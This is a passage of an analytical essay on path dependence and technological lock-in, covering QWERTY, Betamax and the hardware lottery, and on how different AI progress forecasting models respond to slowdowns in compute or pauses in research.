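At first, everyone follows their own preference. Once A is three adopters ahead, even type S gets more from A than from B, so everyone chooses A from then on and A is locked in. B can lock in the same way. The table shows what happens when three adopters of each type arrive in different orders.

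| Order of arrival | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R R R S S S | A A A A A A | A has locked in |
| S S S R R R | B B B B B B | B has locked in |
| R S R S R S | A B A B A B | Still tied |

*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats A's lead as a random walk that moves up or down by one with each new adopter until one technology is locked in. With these payoffs, lock-in occurs when either technology leads by three, which takes nine adopters on average. A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 3)/6, so it is one half at the start and rises to two thirds if the first adopter chooses A.

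The more popular technology can also lose. If 60% of arrivals are type R, B still wins 23% of the time. B wins this often only when increasing returns are strong. If each adoption adds only 0.2 to later payoffs, a technology needs a lead of 13 adoptions to lock in, and B wins only about 1 time in 200. With diminishing returns, early leads disappear and the market ends up evenly split.

Lock-in also becomes more expensive to reverse as A's lead grows. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade the next type S adopter to choose B when A leads by three, but the subsidy would have to be more than 97.5 when A leads by 100.

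### Keyboards and video recorders

David's example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes, who applied for a typewriter patent with his partners in 1867, spent years rearranging the keys because the typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Remington took over manufacturing in 1873 and settled the layout. By the start of the 1880s, America had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars soon appeared. Some had a more sensible keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

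QWERTY won anyway, and David attributes this largely to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was designed for Remington's keyboard. Typists' skills had to match their machines, and each keyboard became cheaper to use as it spread. Typists could not easily change their habits, so the main producers of rival machines, who could change a keyboard cheaply, began to offer QWERTY too.

David also makes the stronger claim that the industry standardised on the "wrong system". He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

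Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call the keyboard case "highly problematic". They object that economists often confuse three claims about early choices. The first is that an early choice lasts without doing harm. The second is that it turns out to be a mistake nobody could have foreseen. The third is that people knew of a better option and could feasibly have adopted it, but didn't. Only the third implies a market failure, and they think it requires very restrictive assumptions.

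They illustrate this with an example from Arthur's paper in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but adopters get more from B once more than 30 people use it. If adopters know this and expect more than 30 users, they should all choose B. If nobody knows it, nobody could have chosen better. A mistake is avoidable only if someone knows that B is better but has no way to profit from knowing it, such as buying the rights to B and subsidising its first users.

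Knowing which option is better may not be enough to solve the problem, though. If each adopter expects the others to choose A, choosing A is rational even for someone who knows that B would be better for everyone. David points out that a system could win merely because buyers expected it to.

Sony's Betamax video recorder had an early lead in a market with increasing returns, but it lost to VHS, which customers preferred. Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS launched there in 1977 with a larger cassette that could record for longer, and it outsold Betamax within months. Liebowitz and Margolis show that this history hardly fits the common claim that VHS was an inferior technology that won by chance.

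The argument over keyboards continued for decades. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, said Liebowitz and Margolis's classification was of limited use at best. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) replied that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies had no empirical support in private markets. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. The critics of lock-in claims seem to have the stronger case on avoidable mistakes.

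Whether a mistake was avoidable matters less for forecasting AI capability than for identifying market failure. If researchers chose a design that later turned out to be worse than one they had no way to assess, AI would be less capable than the same effort could have made it. Liebowitz and Margolis would not count this as a market failure, but a model based only on total inputs would still fail to account for the lost capability.

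### The hardware lottery

In AI, increasing returns may come from computer chips. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the main example. Researchers invented backpropagation, the method networks use to learn from their errors, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989, researchers had most of the ingredients of modern deep networks (those with many layers). But Hooker estimates that these networks took about three decades to gain wide acceptance, largely because the available computers didn't suit them. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which a computer can do in parallel, but ordinary processors work largely in sequence and spend much of their time moving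 data to and from memory.

Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films, were much better than ordinary processors at training neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Software also mattered. LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI researchers favoured until the mid-1990s, suited systems based on logical rules and made neural networks awkward to build.

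Once neural networks had become the dominant approach, companies began to design chips for them. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years to develop, an investment that pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts for more than three years. Designers therefore concentrate on calculations that already have commercial uses, which makes it harder for unusual ideas to compete. For example, capsule networks, an alternative design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips.

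Slow training doesn't show that capsule networks would have won on other hardware, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test. The history of neural networks also shows that a losing idea can recover. But a delay of three decades would be effectively permanent for someone forecasting the next ten years.

### Is the Transformer's dominance lock-in or superiority?

The Transformer's dominance could owe something to a hardware lottery, because it suits GPUs well. But it also needs fewer operations than the older LSTM to reach the same loss. The number of operations doesn't depend on how fast a chip performs them, so a good fit with GPUs can't directly explain this advantage.

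If Forethought is right that large training runs reveal a good method even when developers use it badly, researchers could not have overlooked the Transformer for long. But that doesn't show that the Transformer is better than designs nobody has tried at a large scale.

A rival design that needed half as many operations as the Transformer, but performed them at a fifth of the speed on today's chips, would take 2.5 times as long to train, so every laboratory would sensibly stay with the Transformer. On chips that performed both designs' operations at the same speed, the rival would take half as long to train as the Transformer.

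To tell whether the Transformer leads because of lock-in or because it is better, researchers would need to compare it with rival designs on both operations and training time, at several scales, with equal effort spent on tuning each design. A rival that needed fewer operations but took longer to train would suggest lock-in, while one that needed more of both would suggest that the Transformer is better. Counting operations isn't a perfectly neutral test, because a design may need to move so much data that no practical chip could run it quickly.

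Liebowitz and Margolis's argument about profit applies here too. A developer that knew of a much better design could pay for suitable chips and keep the savings, so a large, known advantage should not go unused for long. Lock-in is more plausible if a rival design looks unimpressive in small tests, so that nobody pays for a large test. Meanwhile, researchers keep improving the Transformer. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others, which doesn't help designs without that step.

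### Did discoveries have to wait for compute?

If each discovery became possible only when researchers had enough compute, the growth of compute would largely determine the order of discoveries and leave little room for chance. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

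For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train all the models in the original paper. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips, because some methods need many chips at once but little total compute. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, and the number for the other 27 varied enormously. Most of the nine were more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

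| Innovation | Date | Compute used in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Chinchilla's balance of model size and text | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Training models to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |

Barnett then asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half needed no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing speed than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. But the two limits rule out different innovations, and Barnett's full list suggests that only about a third would have been possible under both.

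Compute doesn't seem to have fixed the order of discoveries very tightly. The Transformer's inventors used a machine with eight GPUs, which at full theoretical speed could have done all the training in their paper in about five and a half days. Chips a tenth as fast could have done it in about eight weeks. Someone could probably have run those experiments a few years earlier, although the Transformer's advantage would have been less obvious in smaller tests.

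The published figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so researchers used more compute than this. But they might have managed with less if they had been forced to economise. Barnett therefore treats the figures as a lower bound on the compute researchers used, not on what they needed.

The study counts each innovation separately and ignores the work it built on, which is a more serious problem for questions about order. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed the experiments behind DeepSeek's method of balancing work between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, but not those behind DeepSeekMoE, the mixture-of-experts design in which DeepSeek used that method. The count therefore includes the refinement even though the design it was meant to improve might not have existed under that limit.

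Compute may also matter more in future. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the amount of compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation will use 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Part of the rise may have happened only because researchers had more compute available.

Missing a discovery may do less lasting harm if its benefits grow with compute, because the discovery becomes easier to spot later. Methods whose benefits don't grow could stay hidden for longer, but missing one with a small benefit does little harm. A lasting loss is more likely when several changes work only in combination, because researchers who test them one at a time may reject them all.

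### One laboratory and the whole field

A laboratory that makes a bad early choice can often copy a better one. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that open models lag by four months, which is about 5 points on the ECI at the recent pace of progress. This suggests that late entrants don't have to repeat the whole path. If early advantages compounded strongly within each laboratory, the leaders should pull further ahead over time. The short lag is evidence against this, though we can't tell from a single estimate whether the gap is growing.

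Laboratories also seem able to reach similar capability levels using somewhat different techniques. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were both among the best open models when they came out, yet Barnett lists only five of the 36 innovations as common to both, including the Transformer and the AdamW optimizer. The true overlap is probably larger, because the list depends partly on which earlier work each developer cited.

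The field as a whole may still be path dependent. Laboratories share the Transformer because they read the same papers, so their agreement doesn't show that separate groups would have arrived at it independently. We would see similar recipes whether the Transformer was the best design or everyone had locked in to it. Copying reduces the effect of one laboratory's early choices, but it may increase the effect of the field's early choices because fewer groups explore alternatives.

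Independent discovery is better evidence that the field can recover from missed opportunities. Researchers invented backpropagation at least three times. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer that nobody built, and others rediscovered its main ideas about a century later. But these examples can mislead, because we know only about lost ideas that somebody eventually found again.

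The history of neural networks is the clearest case of chance affecting the whole field. Several groups built specialised parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but too few sold for the machines to survive, and many were better suited to logic programs than to neural networks. The chips that finally made deep networks practical existed because people wanted better graphics. If the market for video games had been smaller, researchers with the same ideas might have had to wait considerably longer.

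## How does the choice of model change a forecast?

AI forecasters reduce the past to a few numbers, such as a date, a stock of software improvements or the size of the latest training run, and project them forward. No working forecast records which ideas researchers found and in what order. Very different models can give similar dates while compute and research grow at their usual rates, but their dates differ much more when that growth changes.

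### Forecasting from dates and from inputs

METR's own extrapolation uses the date as its only input. It plots the logarithm of the time horizon against models' release dates and extends a straight line, so the doubling time stays fixed. Going from o3's 110 minutes in spring 2025 to a working month of about 160 hours takes roughly 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would get there in early 2029. Nothing accumulates in this model, and a collapse in chip production would not change the forecast unless someone fitted a new line.

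In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that forecast, partly from inputs, when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Training compute in the model depends on spending and chip prices, and spending growth slows as spending nears a maximum share of world output. Until it approaches a ceiling, algorithmic efficiency depends only on the date, so it would improve just as fast if spending stopped growing. The model's median date was 2029, and its 90th percentile was 2084.

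Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, also makes efficiency depend on the date, but adds up the compute bought each year with a constant budget. Skipping a year of spending would lower that total but would not slow the efficiency doublings. Lu then puts the total into a scaling law for single training runs, so the result may not be reliable for any particular model.

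Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE make software progress depend on research. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both start with an estimate of the training compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, and anchor that estimate to the human brain. They divide AI research into many tasks, which AI systems gradually take over as effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows. AI labour and experimental compute raise software efficiency, following an equation like Jones's, and the resulting growth in effective compute allows more automation.

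In both models, software efficiency is the stock that accumulates, and the compute requirement for AGI is fixed. Slower compute growth delays progress through smaller training runs, fewer experiments and later automation. Errors in the inputs matter just as much. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and with the newer data the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

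### If compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to METR's trend if developers could not keep expanding their compute so quickly. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input. Under steady growth, this gives

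growth of horizon = κ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where κ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs. The ratio λ/β, the returns to research, is the indirect effect of more compute for experiments. These values stay fixed, as does the division of compute between training and experiments, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, which halves the growth rate in logarithms, a seven-month doubling time would become fourteen months.

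The researchers applied this to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because models have further to go when the slowdown begins.

As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope fitted both families fairly well, but the trend levelled off somewhat at the top. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on the levelling off, which can barely be measured with data from only two model families.

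The model also leaves out labour. Including human staff makes little difference, since halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including AI labour could matter much more. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. METR found that Anthropic's progress sped up, mostly through the use of AI, without faster growth in training compute. This counts against treating compute as the only research input, but it doesn't refute the model outright, because compute for experiments could have grown faster.

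### How one forecast moved by five years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. The model behind it predicted that a "superhuman coder", an AI that could replace a company's programmers and work much faster, would arrive in January 2027. The model that replaced it in December 2025 predicted the same milestone for December 2031.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes only about one of those five years to revised parameter estimates. Another two come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. Slower projected growth in compute and staff adds about a year, and so does counting experimental compute as an input to research.

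Part of the correction concerned cumulative learning. In the old model, if AI systems permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation. The forecasters hadn't noticed they were assuming this.

In the new model, coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments a company can run. Research effort is this number multiplied by research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort raises software efficiency through Jones's equation. AI systems gradually supply more of the coding and the taste. The company divides its compute between training, experiments and AI labour in fixed proportions, so a slowdown in compute reduces both training and research, and delays the AI systems that would have helped with the research.

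The result is sensitive to how the forecaster extends the time horizon trend. The model uses the horizon to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, preferred a trend that bends upwards, which gave a forecast of 2029. An exponential trend gave 2034 with his other settings unchanged, but 2030 if the horizon doubled every four months, as it recently had.

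By April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland had shortened their median timelines for an Automated Coder by about a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this partly to a shorter estimated doubling time, 4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5, and partly to Kokotajlo's lower estimate of the horizon needed.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method that relies less on the time horizon. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. For that quantity to grow from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

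The August version also simulates the leading company's training run. A software improvement now helps only after the company has trained a model with it, which makes the fastest accelerations less likely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that this change also lets users test policies that cut the compute available for AI development. Its forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown has to be added as a separate assumption.

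### The same evidence in several models

METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 surprised the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even under the most aggressive August settings, the forecast chance of a pace that high that month was below 4%.

The forecasters then used several models to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI. Extending the improvement in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The full model gave a median of February 2027 when the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. When they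 also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the forecast moved later, because simulations that had accelerated more gradually were likely to keep doing so.

The February date deserves particular caution because it comes from an unusual group of simulations in a model that the evidence had just contradicted. Some of those simulations may match the present for the wrong reasons. The starting figure is also uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warned that its estimate relies on tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison.

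### When better AI speeds up research

A steep feedback from capability to research can make early progress a very poor guide to later progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over that period:

dF/dt = θ · 10^F · √(xK)

K is installed compute, x is the share used for capability research, and θ sets the overall pace. The factor 10^F makes the same compute produce progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start. Compute doubles every six months, but because of the square root, research capacity doubles only once a year.

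Capability takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the index and only 3 to cover the second, so the whole period lasts 18 months. Research capacity grows 2.8-fold over the period and research productivity grows tenfold, so capability rises 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. A forecaster who extended the average pace of the first 15 months would expect the second half to take another 15. If compute stayed at its initial level, progress would still speed up, but the period would last about 32 months.

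If F is the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, this is Jones's equation with a negative β. Gan chose the tenfold increase for illustration and took the 18 months from an AI Futures scenario, so neither is an estimate. The halfway point also depends on how the index spaces capability levels.

The table compares what the main models keep from the past and what happens in them when compute growth slows.

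| Model | What accumulates | What stays fixed | Effect of slower compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's extrapolation | Nothing | The horizon's doubling time | None |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | Nothing; efficiency follows the date | The trend in algorithmic progress | Smaller training runs, unchanged algorithms |
| Davidson's model and GATE | Software efficiency | The compute requirement for AGI | Smaller runs, less research, later automation |
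| AI Futures | Software efficiency | The division of compute between uses | Smaller runs, less research, later automation |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Algorithmic efficiency | κ, λ/β and the division of compute | A proportional slowdown in the horizon |
| Gan | Capability | How strongly capability speeds up research | Slower progress, but research productivity still rises |

### A year without research

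Suppose a field's research effort has tripled every year, and then all research stops for a year. A pure time trend gives the same forecast as before, because it depends only on the date.

Under the solved growth equation, algorithmic efficiency depends on a running total of research. Let λ and the total both be 1 when the halt begins. Without a halt, the total would have reached 3 after one year, 9 after two and 27 after three. The halt keeps it at 1 for the first year. If effort then returns to the level it would have had, the next two years add their usual 6 and 18 units, so the total is 7 instead of 9 after two years and 25 instead of 27 after three.

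The field never recovers the missing 2 units, but they become a shrinking share of the total. At threefold growth a year, going from 7 to 9 takes log(9/7)/log(3), or about 0.23 years, while going from 25 to 27 takes only 0.07 years. The value of β does not change these delays, because it affects only how much efficiency a given total produces.

The value of λ matters. If λ is 1/2, the running total grows by only 73% a year, so the lost year remains a larger part of the total. If the halt also stops hiring and chip purchases, effort restarts at its old level and the whole path shifts later.

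| Model | Delay when the halt ends | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time trend | 0 years | 0 years | 0 years |
| Cumulative effort, λ = 1, effort returns to its planned level | 1 year | 0.23 years | 0.07 years |
| The same, with λ = 1/2 | 1 year | 0.51 years | 0.28 years |
| The whole effort path shifts by a year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |

A legal ban on research might resemble the second or third row if companies kept buying chips and training staff. A loss of funding would be closer to the last row. After a ban ended, effort might not return fully to its planned level, because some of the planned effort would have come from AI systems that the field had not yet built.

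Gan's model includes this feedback and assumes that compute keeps growing during a halt. With Gan's settings, a 12-month halt at the start of the period delays its end by only about 5 months. The same halt at the halfway point delays it by nearly 11 months. Only 3 months of work remain by then, so the extra compute can't save much time.

The growth of unused compute also affects agreements between rivals. In Gan's main example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had just stopped. If both paused for two years and the country behind then secretly resumed, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the capability gap had not changed, so inspectors would have less than half as much time to notice.

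### A year without more compute

Suppose research continues but training runs stay the same size for a year. In the earlier example, a normal year's fourfold growth in training compute adds 6 index points and a 2.5-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 4.

If the algorithms help equally at every scale, the year without larger runs still adds 4 points. If some of their benefit instead grows with compute, as F^0.3, fourfold growth in compute would by itself have raised efficiency 1.5-fold. With compute fixed, efficiency then grows only 1.65-fold, which adds about 2 points.

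| | From compute | From algorithms | Total gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 6 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Fixed compute, same algorithmic gain at every scale | 0 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Fixed compute, part of the gain depends on scale | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |

The developer recovers the missing scale-dependent gains once it trains a model as large as it originally planned. But a shortage of chips for experiments would also slow research, so the true gain could be smaller than either figure in the table.

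The proportional rule from Whitfill and colleagues predicts a smaller gain, of zero. They derived it for steady growth, after efficiency has adjusted to a new rate of compute growth. They estimate that half of this adjustment takes months while inputs are growing quickly. The adjustment takes much longer when growth stops, so the rule is more reliable for a moderate slowdown than for a complete stop. For example, if λ and β are both 1 and experimental compute had been tripling, efficiency would still double in the first year of constant compute and rise by about half in the second.

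### Should forecasters simply extend the line?

Extending a trend line by date avoids the need to forecast spending, chip production or staff, any of which could be wrong. The measured slope already includes the net effect of better tools, harder problems and growing investment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which would give METR's trend several more years. The same post describes many of its model's parameters as intuitive guesses.

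The participant who made the semiconductor comparison accepted that a collapse in investment would break a trend, but expected smaller influences in opposite directions mostly to cancel out. However, if a large change in investment would break the trend, a moderate one should alter it. Influences that cancelled out in the past may not do so once one of them changes. For example, developers could run short of chips, electricity or money, and AI systems could take over more of the research.

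The choice of model matters more in longer forecasts. Suppose compute growth halves. The old trend line still has the time horizon doubling every 7 months, while the proportional model has it doubling every 14. After one year, the old line predicts a 3.3-fold increase and the proportional model a 1.8-fold increase. METR's measurements of recent models are so uncertain that it would be hard to tell from a single one which prediction was right. After three years, the predictions are 35-fold and 6-fold.

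For the next few months, extending the trend line by date is hard to improve on unless the inputs have already changed sharply. Over several years, this method assumes that nothing important will change in compute or research. The forecast also depends on the line's slope. Using the recent doubling time of four months instead of METR's original seven can move a distant milestone by years.

Some forecasters combine the approaches. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. At that pace, the scenario's takeoff would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then adjusted for the slower growth they expected in training compute and staff. The adjustment is sensible, but it requires forecasting those inputs, and the main attraction of the date-based method is avoiding such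 forecasts.

### Could the 2026 pauses settle the question?

AI laboratories paused some of their training in 2026, but a short pause has too small an expected effect to serve as the missing experiment. At 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress amounts to about half a point, while Epoch AI's 90% range for the best score in early September was nine points wide. In the example with λ at 1 and effort tripling, the delay from a two-week halt would shrink to about five days within a year.

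Research may also continue while training is paused, as staff write code, prepare data and analyse old experiments, and the company may move its chips to other work. Public scores follow release dates, so a developer that finishes a model on time but holds it back for safety tests will appear to have slowed down.

METR's review of Anthropic avoids that last problem because it included unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three of these models between July and October 2026. But the doubling METR found is an average over a year, so it can't show how a pause of a few weeks affected progress, and faster AI-assisted research could easily hide the loss.

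According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR was examining Anthropic's data when the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace on 12 September. Because his call was a proposal rather than a measured reduction in research effort, the doubled rate of progress is weak evidence of how AI development responds to a real halt.

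A useful test would need weekly records of staff, experiments and compute before, during and after a pause, and a comparison of new and old algorithms at the same training compute. If researchers kept working while training runs stopped growing, the comparison could show how much progress depended on larger runs. If research stopped as well, the speed of the recovery would show whether developers had postponed the work or permanently lost the time.
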